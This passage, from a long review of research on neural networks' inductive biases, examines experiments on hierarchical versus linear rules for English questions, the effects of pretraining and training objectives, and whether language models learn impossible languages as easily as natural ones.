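| LSTM with attention | 99 | 98 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Transformer | 0 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the LSTMs trained on a single string of 40 a's learned to produce one b for each a. Weiss and colleagues had shown that LSTMs can count, and this result shows that they also tend to count. Convolutional networks and transformers almost always repeated the output from training, whatever the new input.

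The LSTMs' preference depended on the length of the example. When the training string had 20 a's, most LSTMs without attention doubled the number, but when it had 10, 95% of them added 10.

Only five of the 100 LSTMs without attention copied the middle letter perfectly, but description length showed a wider bias toward that rule. The outputs of the middle-letter rule had a description length of 31 nats, compared with 62 for those of the fifth-letter rule.

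Kharitonov and Chaabouni call copying the middle letter a hierarchical rule because they treat the strings as nested, but a model can pass their test without using nesting. Every test string has either one letter between two equal runs of another or the same letter throughout, so copying the rarest letter present gives the same answers as copying the middle one. So does the rule "answer b if the number of b's is odd." Neither of these rules uses nesting or even the order of the letters, so a transformer that passed the test may have learned something quite unlike grammar. The test included no strings such as *abaaa*, in which the middle letter is not the rarest.

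### Architectures as linguistic theories

Baroni uses these results against a common argument about innateness. Tal Linzen told him that if a simulation shows the data are enough for learning a phenomenon, "maybe there's nothing to explain!" Baroni replies that the network's architecture also contributed, which is why he treats architectures as linguistic theories. On this view, a network's success supports the theory built into its architecture rather than the claim that data alone are enough.

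The letter-string results support Baroni's main point. From the same four examples, all 100 convolutional networks learned to copy the fifth letter and none of the transformers did. But Baroni wrongly lists LSTMs without attention among the networks that strongly prefer the fifth letter. None of those LSTMs followed that rule, and their description lengths favour the other one.

It is hard to treat an architecture as a theory mainly because the training settings also affect which rule it learns. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one. In the main experiment, each unit had a 50% chance of being off. When they removed dropout, only 5% of transformers copied the middle letter perfectly, and the LSTMs no longer had a significant preference for either rule. When they set dropout to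 20%, all the transformers copied the middle letter.

Other settings mattered less. Changing the number of layers, the number of hidden units or the length of the symbol vectors reversed a preference in only three of 136 cases. But with vectors of 256 numbers, at least 85% of LSTMs applied *thrice* to new symbols, whereas none did with vectors of 16. Description length also began to favour this rule in transformers, which had previously preferred to ignore *thrice*.

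The architecture therefore has a large effect, but a theory in Baroni's sense would also have to specify the training settings. Baroni himself points out that good linguistic theories predict patterns nobody has looked for yet, whereas most researchers only check whether networks have learned patterns linguists already know.

### The first auxiliary or the main one

English yes-no questions provide a test closer to the dispute over universal grammar. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained encoder-decoders to turn statements into questions. The following sentence separates the two rules:

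*Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle.*

The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause and gives *Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?* The linear rule moves the first auxiliary and gives *Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?*

The networks saw no questions of this kind during training. Their examples were simple questions and questions with a relative clause after the verb, for which both rules move the same auxiliary. They also had to copy statements unchanged, including some with a relative clause on the subject. The only new part of the test was turning such a statement into a question. Few networks got the whole question right, so McCoy and colleagues looked only at its first word, which was enough to identify the rule. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same design to questions in English and German.

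McCoy and colleagues combined three recurrent networks with three forms of attention and trained each combination 100 times. Bahdanau and colleagues used attention by content for translation. Attention by location selects input positions using only the decoder's state. The table gives the median percentage of questions that began with the main auxiliary.

| Network | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
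|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | did not learn the task | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Most designs followed the linear rule, but no single part of the architecture explains the pattern. The simple recurrent network scored highest with attention by content, and the GRU with attention by location. Runs of the same design also differed greatly. Simple recurrent networks with attention by content scored anywhere from 17% to 90%, although they differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

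McCoy and colleagues could partly explain why the GRU and the LSTM differed. The limit on a GRU's hidden values keeps it from counting the way an LSTM can. A network that counts can keep track of word positions, which might make "the first auxiliary" easier to learn. To test this, they removed the limit from the GRU and added one to the LSTM, both with location-based attention. The GRU's score fell from 78% to 54%, and the LSTM's rose from 5% to 43%. So a detail with no obvious connection to grammar changed how often the networks chose the hierarchical rule.

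A second task showed that the GRU and the simple recurrent network had no general preference for hierarchical rules. The networks had to put sentences such as *my zebra by the yaks swam* into the present tense. The verb should agree with *zebra* and become *swims*, but a linear rule that uses the nearest noun gives *swim*. All the recurrent networks that learned the task followed the linear rule almost every time, including those that had done well on questions. Only one network reliably chose the hierarchical rule in both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. Its encoder and decoder were built around the correct phrase tree of each sentence, which the researchers supplied.

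The other networks could learn the hierarchical rule for questions. When McCoy and colleagues added examples that fit only that rule, a GRU without attention chose the right first word every time. It did equally well when the added examples fit only the linear rule. The network could therefore learn either rule, and its behavior after training on ambiguous examples reflected a preference between them.

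Children hear many constructions at once, so evidence about one might help them learn another. McCoy and colleagues tested this by training a single GRU on both tasks, with tense examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. Its score on questions rose from 1% to 9%. In the reverse case, unambiguous questions raised the score on tense to 99%, but only after the researchers added auxiliaries to the tense sentences. They suspect that this improvement was spurious, because the statements in the question task already contained the kind of agreement that the tense task tested.

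These results seem to conflict with those for letter strings, where LSTMs leaned towards the rule that Kharitonov and Chaabouni call hierarchical. They attribute the difference to dropout, since McCoy and colleagues switched off units with a probability of only 10%. Dropout may explain part of the difference, but Kharitonov and Chaabouni did not vary it on English questions. Without dropout, their LSTMs also lost their preference rather than switching to the linear rule. A simpler explanation is that the letter strings do not test hierarchy.

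### Transformers without earlier text

By 2021 transformers did well on many tests of grammar, but most had been trained on huge collections of text. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained small transformers from random weights on the same kind of ambiguous questions. The median transformer chose the main auxiliary in 0.03% of cases, with almost no variation over ten runs. One GRU with attention reached a median of 33%, so the transformers had the stronger linear preference.

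Petty and Frank used three other tasks. In the tense task, the transformers again made the verb agree with the nearest noun. When negating *Because the cat will swim the bird will sing*, they put *not* after the first *will* instead of the one in the main clause. In *The boy by the king sees himself*, they usually matched *himself* with the king, while LSTMs without attention matched it with the boy in a median of 66% of cases.

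The transformers also did best on new sentences of the types they had seen in training, so their failures did not come from generally poor learning. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers owe their success on grammar tests mainly to their massive training sets. Later work supported their emphasis on training text, but it also showed that they had not tried every way of training a transformer.

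### What earlier text supplies

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of pretraining, the earlier stage in which their models had learned to restore damaged text. They trained four pretrained transformers further on ambiguous questions. Two of the transformers, mT5 and mBART, had been pretrained on many languages. The table gives the percentage of test questions that began with the main auxiliary.

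| Network | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM from random weights | 11 | 33 |
| Transformer from random weights | 7 | 5 |
| T5 | 87 | not tested |
| mT5 | 99 | 100 |
| BART | 96 | not tested |
| mBART | 59 | 82 |

The pretrained transformers were also much larger than the networks that started from random weights. To separate the effect of size from that of pretraining, Mueller and colleagues gave the large transformers random weights and trained them on the questions alone. Even at their best point in training, these networks chose the main auxiliary no more than half the time and did not consistently follow either rule. The hierarchical preference therefore came from pretraining.

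It is less clear how mT5 learned the rule from its training text. Mueller and colleagues searched a sample of 118 million English sentences from the training data for statements next to the corresponding questions. They found 13 pairs with more than one auxiliary, and both rules fit all 13. From the frequency of relative clauses, they estimated that the full English training data contained about two pairs that fit only one of the rules, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the rule by memorizing such pairs.

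But even without the corresponding statement, a question whose subject contains a relative clause gives a network evidence about where English puts its auxiliaries. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the pretrained networks had probably seen such questions. They consider it unlikely that the networks simply produced familiar-looking output, partly because many of the networks' answers were ungrammatical in other ways. Some, for example, kept a second copy of the auxiliary in its original place.

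Mueller and colleagues estimate that mT5 learned from about 57 billion English tokens, far more than any child hears. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a hierarchical preference from text, but not that the amount of language a child hears would be enough.

### Training long after the examples are learned

Designers often stop training a network once it no longer improves on new examples like those it was trained on. This practice, called early stopping, saves computation and usually prevents the network from memorizing its data. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that early stopping had also kept researchers from seeing what transformers could learn from ambiguous questions.

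Researchers trained transformers from random weights for 300,000 steps, continuing long after the networks had mastered the familiar sentences. When early stopping would have ended the training, the networks chose the main auxiliary less than 40% of the time on average. By the end, the average had reached about 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect. Such late improvement is called "grokking", and other researchers had first described it in small arithmetic tasks.

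Depth also affected which rule the networks learned. Murty and colleagues trained networks with between 2 and 10 layers, ten times at each depth. Most networks of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule, while the shallowest and deepest rarely did. Earlier researchers had mostly used 1 to 3 layers or 12, so they had missed the best range.

Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a network's computation on a sentence resembled one that joins words into phrases step by step. The resemblance was greatest at the depth at which networks generalized best. But even networks that chose the wrong auxiliary developed internal groupings close to the correct phrases, so a network can represent phrases without using them to form questions.

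These transformers had no components designed specifically to handle phrases, and they had not been trained on any earlier text. Petty and Frank's conclusion that transformers generalize linearly holds only for the procedure they used. Murty and colleagues had also changed what the networks had to predict, so it remained unclear which part of the new procedure caused the different result.

### Text that resembles a child's

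The artificial question data are unlike what children hear. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on speech to North American children, drawn from a 9.6-million-word collection. Its sentences average five words, compared with 25 on Wikipedia. Both kinds of network learned to predict the next word better than a standard statistical model that used only the preceding four words.

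Yedetore and colleagues then gave the networks six versions of each test question. Each version put either the first auxiliary or the main auxiliary at the front and deleted the first, the main one or neither from its original place. For *The dog who has seen a boy did try*, the correct version is *Did the dog who has seen a boy try?* The networks most often preferred *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?* The two differ only in their first word, so to reject the wrong one, a network has to detect that *has* does not fit *try* eight words later.

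In two of the six versions, the main auxiliary is at the front and the first auxiliary stays in place, so neither step depends on word order. LSTMs preferred one of these two in 26% of cases and transformers in 27%, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random. Because the two architectures gave such similar results, Yedetore and colleagues suspect that the training data mattered more than the differences between the networks.

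They also trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs taken from speech to children. Some of the networks had first been pretrained to predict the next word. The results were broadly similar, with the networks' choices depending on word order and on particular words. Pretraining did not produce the hierarchical preference that it had produced in mT5.

Children occasionally make errors that fit the linear rule, but they reliably prefer the hierarchical one. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that children either have stronger biases than these networks or use information other than words. Their data could not distinguish the two explanations, because transcripts leave out everything a child sees, as well as intonation, which can mark the boundaries of phrases. The study is still much better evidence about children than the experiments with large pretrained models,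 because the amount and type of text roughly matched what children hear.

### What the network has to predict

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that Murty and colleagues' result differed from earlier ones because of what the models were trained to predict. Murty and colleagues' language models had to predict every word of both the statement and the question, while the earlier encoder-decoders had to predict only the words of the question.

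Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives, including these two, on English and German questions and three other tasks. All the networks started from random weights and trained for a long time. Only the language models consistently favoured the hierarchical rule in all the tasks. On English questions they averaged about 75% over five runs, with some reaching 100%. The effect was not specific to transformers. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as a language model, but not when trained to predict only the question.

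The closest comparison trained the same transformer but counted only its errors on the words of the question. In the best setting, it averaged 60%, and three of five runs were perfect. On German questions and on changing active sentences to passive ones, some versions did as well as the full language model. Predicting the statement therefore helps but is not strictly necessary.

One likely reason for the benefit is that a network can copy a statement without learning any grammar, but needs some grammar to predict one well. In *my walrus who doesn't sing does move*, predicting *does* after the relative clause requires the network to connect it with *walrus*. Learning to predict such sentences may therefore teach the network phrases that are also useful for forming questions.

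Chomsky compared the two rules by themselves and considered the linear one simpler. Ahuja and colleagues compared whole grammars for a related task in which verbs had to agree with their subjects. They scored each grammar on how compact it was and how well it predicted the sentences. Grammars with nested phrases usually scored better than grammars that built sentences word by word. In one data set the word-by-word grammar scored better, and transformers trained on that data did not learn the hierarchical rule. The comparison covers few data sets, but it fits the idea that a rule can be complicated by itself and still be part of the simplest grammar for the language.

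A trained network may also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it chose the main auxiliary 30% of the time, and searched for sets of attention heads to switch off. Switching off one set made it choose the main auxiliary every time, and switching off another made it never do so, although it still correctly formed the kinds of questions it had been trained on. The subnetwork that followed the linear rule appeared after about 6,000 training steps and the one that followed the hierarchical rule after about 9,000. Both remained at the end of training.

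The search for the hierarchical version used 100 test sentences with their correct answers, but the search itself is unlikely to have taught the rule, because the same procedure found neither version in networks with random weights. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule fit, the linear version no longer appeared. Ambiguous examples thus seem to lead the network to learn both rules, with its final behavior depending on which one comes to dominate. This may also help explain why runs with the same data and architecture can end so differently.

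Next-word prediction is part of the training procedure, so it is one of the biases in place before any data. But it does not guarantee that a network will learn the hierarchical rule, since Yedetore and colleagues also used it and their networks failed to learn the rule from speech to children. The artificial data contain far more relative clauses than that speech does, and half of the artificial examples repeat the same statement.

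### Four kinds of grammar at 10 to 50 million words

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (February 2026) tested how models learn English questions and three other phenomena that linguists have used to argue for innate constraints. They trained transformers and LSTMs to predict the next word in collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly what children hear by the ages of three to five. About three-quarters of each collection was transcribed speech and the rest simple written text. They removed every sentence they could identify that directly demonstrated one of the rules.

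The networks were then scored on how often they gave the grammatical sentence of each pair a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The question pairs contrasted the hierarchical and linear rules. "Islands" are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from, as in the ungrammatical *What did Ruth who helped like the girl?* The reflexive pairs differed in whether *herself* or *himself* had the right antecedent. The tests of *wanna* included *Who do you wanna laugh?*, which English speakers reject. The table gives the transformers' average accuracy over three runs.

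| Training words | Islands | Questions | Reflexives | *Wanna* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 68.2 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 77.7 | 63.6 |
| 30 million | 72.0 | 54.7 | 57.6 | 70.1 | 63.6 |
| 50 million | 72.2 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 84.9 | 69.0 |

Average accuracy over all four phenomena rose with more data, but accuracy on questions did not. At 100 million words, with the direct examples left in, accuracy was 51.9% on questions, compared with 74.7% on average. Questions whose relative clause had its own subject, such as *Will the man who the boy did see leave?*, were especially difficult. LSTMs did no better on questions, and their accuracy fell from 53.4% at 10 million words to 45.8% at 50 million. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test, so the test was not the problem.

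Yang and colleagues also trained networks on collections that contained direct examples of the rules at their natural rate, which for questions was about one sentence in 450. The transformers' accuracy on questions hardly changed, remaining between 53% and 55%, so a shortage of direct examples cannot fully explain their difficulty.

Yang and colleagues interpret scores above 50% as a sign that transformers learn hierarchical patterns from indirect evidence, but the scores on questions don't justify that conclusion. The researchers also tested a simple statistical model that predicts each word from the preceding four. It scored 60.7% on questions after training on 10 million words and 56.9% after 50 million, beating the transformer both times. This model cannot connect an auxiliary with a verb on the far side of a long relative clause, so some of the test pairs must contain local clues. The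 evidence from reflexives is better, because after training on 50 million words the transformer scored 65.1% and the statistical model only 43.1%.

Yang and colleagues cite developmental studies in which children between about three and five already form the relevant questions by the hierarchical rule. Those studies used different procedures from the test for networks, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but this difference can't easily explain the transformers' lack of progress on questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that a learner could reach such generalizations without innate syntax, but that learning as efficiently as children requires biases their networks lack. The results for reflexives and islands give some support to the first claim. The results for questions support only the second, though the networks could also have failed because transcripts leave out information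 they needed.

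## Impossible languages: do networks prefer what humans can learn?

When examples fit two rules, researchers can test which one a network learns. They can also train the network on unambiguous examples from an impossible language, one whose rules lie outside what linguists think human languages allow, and measure how much harder that language is to learn than a real one. If networks learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, they lack the constraints that linguists posit. Pinker and Prince made an early version of this argument when they objected that the past-tense network could learn to reverse words as easily as to copy them.

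The opposite result is harder to interpret. A network that does badly on an impossible language may have a bias that humans share, but the language may also be difficult for any learner.

### "With equal facility"

In 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs such as ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Chomsky has also compared language models to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes". Such a theory explains nothing, because it allows for things that never happen as well as for every law of nature. By the same reasoning, a learner that accepts any rule cannot explain why human languages have some rules and lack others.

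The newspaper article linked to one experiment. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) took the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on agreement and retrained it on about 90 million words of altered English. They inserted a marker at a random point in each sentence and changed what came after it. One version reversed the rest of the sentence, and another repeated a single word 23 times before continuing. A third replaced every later word with a different one, always using the same replacement for the same word. In the table, a slash stands for the marker.

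| Training text | Illustration | Agreement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | *The girl whose cat sleeps drinks tea* | 79.3% |
| Rest reversed | *The girl whose cat / tea drinks sleeps* | 79.3% |
| Word repeated | *The dog / bark bark … bark barks* | 73.2% |
| Vocabulary swapped | *The girl whose cat / under seven green* | 75.6% |

In the repetition test, the repeated word was the wrong form of the verb. The network had to count the repetitions and then choose the form that agreed with a distant subject. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

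These results are good evidence that an LSTM has no strict constraint against such rules, but weaker evidence that it learns them as easily as other rules. Accuracy varied enough between training runs that a real drop of several points could have gone unnoticed. The test also measured accuracy after 40 passes through the data, not how quickly the network learned.

### Shuffling, reversing and counting

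In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the charge on the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each language was a different alteration of BabyLM, a collection of text meant to resemble what an English-speaking child encounters. They trained five networks from random weights on each language and measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences altered in the same way.

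Some of the languages reorder English, and others change how verbs show agreement. In the control version, a marker (S for singular, P for plural) immediately follows the verb, so *cleans* becomes *clean S*. In the impossible versions, the marker comes four words or four tokens after the verb.

Ordinary English had lower perplexity than each of the shuffled languages throughout training. The reversed and counting languages also had higher perplexity than their controls, but the gaps were small. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, later repeated most of the tests. The table gives their GPT-2 results as increases in perplexity over the matching control. The examples omit the marker that the reversed languages and their control contain.

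| Rule | *She cleans his very messy room* becomes | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse everything | *room messy very his cleans She* | 1.1% |
| Reverse after a random point | *She cleans his room messy very* | 9.9% |
| Every other word, then the rest | *She his messy cleans very room* | 30.3% |
| Verb marker four words later | *She clean his very messy room S* | 32.9% |
| One fixed shuffle per sentence length | *very She room his cleans messy* | 58.3% |
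| A new random shuffle each time | *messy his She very room cleans* | 83.9% |

The random shuffle is a poor test of Chomsky's charge. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that it leaves no word order to learn. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so choosing one at random can add as many as 22 bits per sentence that no learner could predict.

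Anyone who knows the other rules can turn the altered sentence back into English, so the altered text contains as much information as the original. A perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on both, so any gap must come from the learner. Bowers and Mitchell object that the fixed shuffles are also unfair, since a different order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to "every other word, then the rest", which is a single short rule and still raised perplexity by 30%.

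Kallini and colleagues examined the counting languages more closely because these most resemble rules that linguists have discussed. They measured the surprisal of the verb marker in its correct place and found it lowest in the control language, but the networks also learned where to put the marker in the other two. Counting tokens was easier than counting words, probably because the network receives its input as tokens. GPT-2 splits *bookshelf* into three tokens, so a marker that follows a fixed number of tokens can land in the middle of the word.

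They also took a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of the network's internal values with those from the plural version of the sentence, and checked whether the network now predicted the plural marker. In all three languages, the networks stored the subject's number at the subject's position in the early layers and then moved it to the position just before the marker. They developed this same mechanism for the counting rules, but later in training than for the natural rule. GPT-2 is thus biased against counting rules but can still learn them.

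### Disagreement beyond English

In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to 12 languages from four families. They trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in English, so every network received the same content. In 11 languages, the real version had lower average perplexity than every shuffled or reversed version at every stage of training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. For French, Italian and Portuguese, some of the gaps shrank or disappeared as training went on.

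But the real languages did not form a separate group from the impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three. This matters less than it may seem, because children can learn Russian even if it is no easier than shuffled English. Perplexity also depends on how a language builds its words and how the tokenizer splits them. Comparing a language with altered versions of itself avoids most of these problems.

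Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, made that comparison in nine languages with six alterations each, and got a very different result. The real language had the lower average perplexity in only 28 of 54 cases, about what chance would give. In most cases the learning curves nearly coincided. Despite their title, Ziv and colleagues call neural networks only relatively unbiased, meaning that nobody gave them the biases linguists have argued for.

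The pooled count hides differences between the alterations. When Ziv and colleagues swapped neighbouring words, the real language did better in eight of nine cases. It did better in only two of nine cases each when they reversed the whole sentence and when they exchanged the first and third words. Both changes leave most neighbouring words next to each other. In the other four alterations, the real language did better in 24 of 36 comparisons, although a figure for four alterations picked out after seeing the results should be treated with caution.

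The designs also differ in how they split text, which could affect the results. Kallini's and Yang's groups shuffled tokens, many of which are pieces of words, so the shuffling broke up words as well as disrupting grammar. Ziv and colleagues split text only at spaces, which kept words whole. If scattered word pieces cause much of the difficulty, the earlier results exaggerate the networks' preference for human grammar. Nobody has yet tested this by changing only the tokenizer.

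Ziv and colleagues also omitted the usual warm-up, which starts training with very small adjustments. They appear to have trained only one network per data set, since they report 81 computing hours for 81 data sets, at about an hour each. Kallini's group trained five networks for each language and Yang's trained three. Ziv and colleagues reply that a sound measure of learnability should not depend on such settings. That is fair, but the nearly identical curves could also mean that their networks had learned little about word order in any language. Testing the networks on ordinary grammar would help rule this out.

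In February 2026, Wang and Ma added LSTMs to the comparison in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*. They trained GPT-2 and LSTMs on ordinary English, reversed English, and a version of English that put *not* at the start of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of the others. The table gives GPT-2's final loss, its average surprisal per token, so lower is better.

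| Training text | English | *Not* placed by counting | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple generated sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| BabyLM | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

The LSTMs showed only small differences between the three languages. This fits Mitchell and Bowers's results and suggests that their disagreement with Kallini and colleagues comes partly from the architecture. But Wang and Ma trained only one network in each condition. The large penalty for reversed sentences is also puzzling, because Ziv's and Jia's groups found that GPT-2 learned complete reversals about as well as the original.

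Jia and colleagues then trained much larger models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on the impossible languages. Meta and Alibaba had already trained these models on trillions of tokens. For Llama with three billion weights, complete reversal no longer raised perplexity, and placing the verb marker four tokens late raised it by only 0.2%. They conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammatical form.

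Their figures suggest that earlier training matters at least as much as size. Placing the marker four words late raised perplexity by 13.2% for the three-billion-parameter Llama but by only 2.2% for a Qwen model one-sixth as large, trained on twice as much text. A model that already knows English can also treat reversed English as a code for it. These results are therefore weak evidence about what an architecture makes easy before any training, but they do show that a small network's initial difficulty need not last.

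### Words that predict each other

Kallini and colleagues suspect that the bias networks share with humans is a preference for information locality, the tendency for words that predict each other to be close together. In *two fluffy dogs*, English puts *fluffy* next to the noun, and *fluffy* is a better clue to the noun than *two* because people count almost anything but call few things fluffy. A learner that prefers locality will pick up patterns between nearby words sooner than patterns between distant ones.

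Locality explains much of the pattern in GPT-2's results. Complete reversal keeps neighbouring words together and is easy to learn. Taking every other word, then the rest, moves neighbours in a 20-word sentence nine or ten places apart and is much harder to learn. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because the fixed shuffles raised perplexity almost twice as much as the every-other-word order, even though a random reordering of 20 words leaves former neighbours only about seven places apart on average. Regularity seems to matter too, since the distance varies from one pair of words to the next in the shuffled languages but hardly changes in the every-other-word language.

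The source of the preference in transformers is also uncertain. Kallini and colleagues attribute it to training on next-word prediction, and suggest that people have it because they process speech as it arrives. Attention by itself does not favour nearby words, so it is not an obvious source. In an LSTM, the gates may explain why the network handled 23 repetitions between a subject and its verb.

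Word order in noun phrases is a subtler test, because the alternatives are all local. Most languages (472 of 576 in one survey) place adjectives closest to the noun, then numerals, then words like *these*. People who are taught an artificial language using only phrases with one modifier favour the same arrangement when asked for phrases with two, even if their native language does the opposite.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave transformers a similar problem. They removed every noun phrase that combined these kinds of modifier from 100 million tokens of English and substituted versions with only one. The training text could contain *two dogs* and *fluffy dogs*, but never *two fluffy dogs*. Networks of three sizes preferred the usual English order in 70% to 76% of 150 pairs of test phrases.

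Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld then checked whether locality could explain this. They measured how much more often each noun and modifier occurred together than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 means no association, adjectives averaged 3.24, numerals 2.59 and words like *these* 0.82. These averages match the usual order, so a learner that simply kept strongly associated words together would produce that order. But for individual phrases, the associations agreed with the networks' choices only 52% to 54% of the time, so the networks had not simply learned to place the most predictive word next to the noun.

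The training text still contained indirect evidence in phrases such as *the two dogs*, from which a network that treats *these* like *the* could infer that *these* comes before *two*. The networks' preference was indeed strongest for that pair. But the same inference should work for *these fluffy dogs*, where the networks' preference was weakest and people's is usually strongest. The study is good evidence that a learner without language-specific parts can acquire a human-like ordering preference from English, but the differences between modifiers suggest that people acquire theirs differently.

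Yang and colleagues found that the choice of measure matters here too. They rewrote noun phrases in four languages to follow a fixed order, and perplexity fell even for orders that no known language uses. A fixed order removes exceptions such as *a beautiful five days*, which makes any text more predictable, so the lower perplexity doesn't show that the networks preferred those orders. They also measured how often a network gave a higher probability to the order it had been trained on than to the alternative. In all four languages, networks trained on the two unattested orders did worse on this test than networks trained on the real language.

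### What people can learn

To judge whether networks resemble people, researchers need to know which languages people cannot learn, and there is little evidence on that. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers a mix of real and invented rules for Italian and Japanese. One invented rule put the negative word after the third word of the sentence, and another formed questions by reversing the statement. The participants learned both kinds of rule but responded faster with the real ones. As they learned the real rules, activity increased in Broca's area, a brain region important for language. With the invented rules, better performance was associated with less activity there.

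Nativists take the brain scans as the main result. They conclude that the participants learned the real rules as language and solved the invented ones as puzzles, so the boundary between possible and impossible languages has a biological basis. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, emphasize that people learned the invented version of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as the real one. If so, people also fail the test that critics set for networks. The data fit both readings, because people can learn two sets of rules about equally well in different ways.

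In 1993 Neil Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. All of them mastered its natural rules. Only the ordinary adults eventually learned to negate a sentence by reversing the subject and the verb, and nobody learned to mark emphasis on the third word. Musso's participants did learn a rule about the third word, so even the two best-known studies produced conflicting results on whether adults can master one.

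Neither study tested children, whose learning universal grammar is meant to explain. The adults already spoke a language, which makes them more like Jia's pretrained models than like a network with random weights. Kallini and Potts note in their December 2025 commentary, *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, that raising children on impossible languages would be deeply unethical. Existing languages are also an imperfect guide to what humans can learn, since migration and contact have helped determine which ones survive.

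The definition of "impossible" adds to the difficulty. Ziv and colleagues reserve the term for languages that violate innate biases specific to language. This restriction is sensible because a language may be missing for other reasons. For example, universal grammar is not needed to explain why no language repeats every sentence four times. Under this definition, however, researchers must already know that humans have language-specific biases, and what they are, before they can classify any language as impossible. An experiment that relies on the classification therefore cannot provide independent evidence for those biases.

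### Hard limits and soft preferences

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes major articles alongside commentaries, carried an exchange on these issues. Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-authored the 2024 GPT-2 study, had argued that language models don't replace linguistic theories but do provide evidence about how a learner can acquire language. They pointed to biases such as information locality and a preference for rules whose answers rarely depend on a single symbol. Their April 2026 paper is the reply to the commentaries.

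In their commentary, Bowers and Mitchell argue that the no-free-lunch theorems make it unsurprising that networks learn a few languages poorly. Even one impossible language that networks learn easily is much more damaging to the claim that they model human learning. Several are now known, including partly and completely reversed English. Children also learn from far less text than language models need. A theory of language acquisition should explain both why children learn so fast and why certain rules never occur, and Bowers and Mitchell think innate constraints explain both.

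Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University who has worked with Ziv's group, also objects to using perplexity as the measure. He and Danny Fox argue that language models do not separate what is correct from what is likely. *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* is grammatical but very improbable, and many ungrammatical slips are common enough to be probable. They also argue that the models do not separate what speakers know from what they can do with limited memory and attention. If Fox and Katzir are right, two languages could have the same perplexity even if a network had learned the grammar of only one. The objection applies to perplexity results whichever side they favour, including the near-ties that Ziv and colleagues report. It has less force against tests on matched pairs of sentences that use the same words and differ only in grammar.

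Futrell and Mahowald reply that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe the 2024 experiment, in which every impossible language, not just two, was harder to learn than its control. Every impossible language was indeed harder, but several of the gaps were small, as Bowers and Mitchell say.

The main disagreement is about what kind of bias a learner needs. A hard constraint rules a grammar out completely, while a soft one only makes it less likely at the start. Suppose a learner initially considers a counting rule 1,000 times less likely than a rule about phrases, and each informative sentence is twice as probable under the counting rule. After ten such sentences the two rules are about equally likely, and after 20 the counting rule is about 1,000 times more likely. A hard constraint would give the counting rule a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence could raise.

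On this view, networks should eventually learn impossible languages, but more slowly than possible ones. Futrell and Mahowald hold that the biases of large networks are mostly soft, and that many are useful for tasks other than language. They allow that people may have innate biases, even some specific to language, but deny that language learning *requires* biases that are both narrowly linguistic and absolute. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz replied that every learner has hard limits, since none can consider a rule that no computer could carry out. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but consider it trivial, because the preferences within those limits have far more influence on what a network learns.

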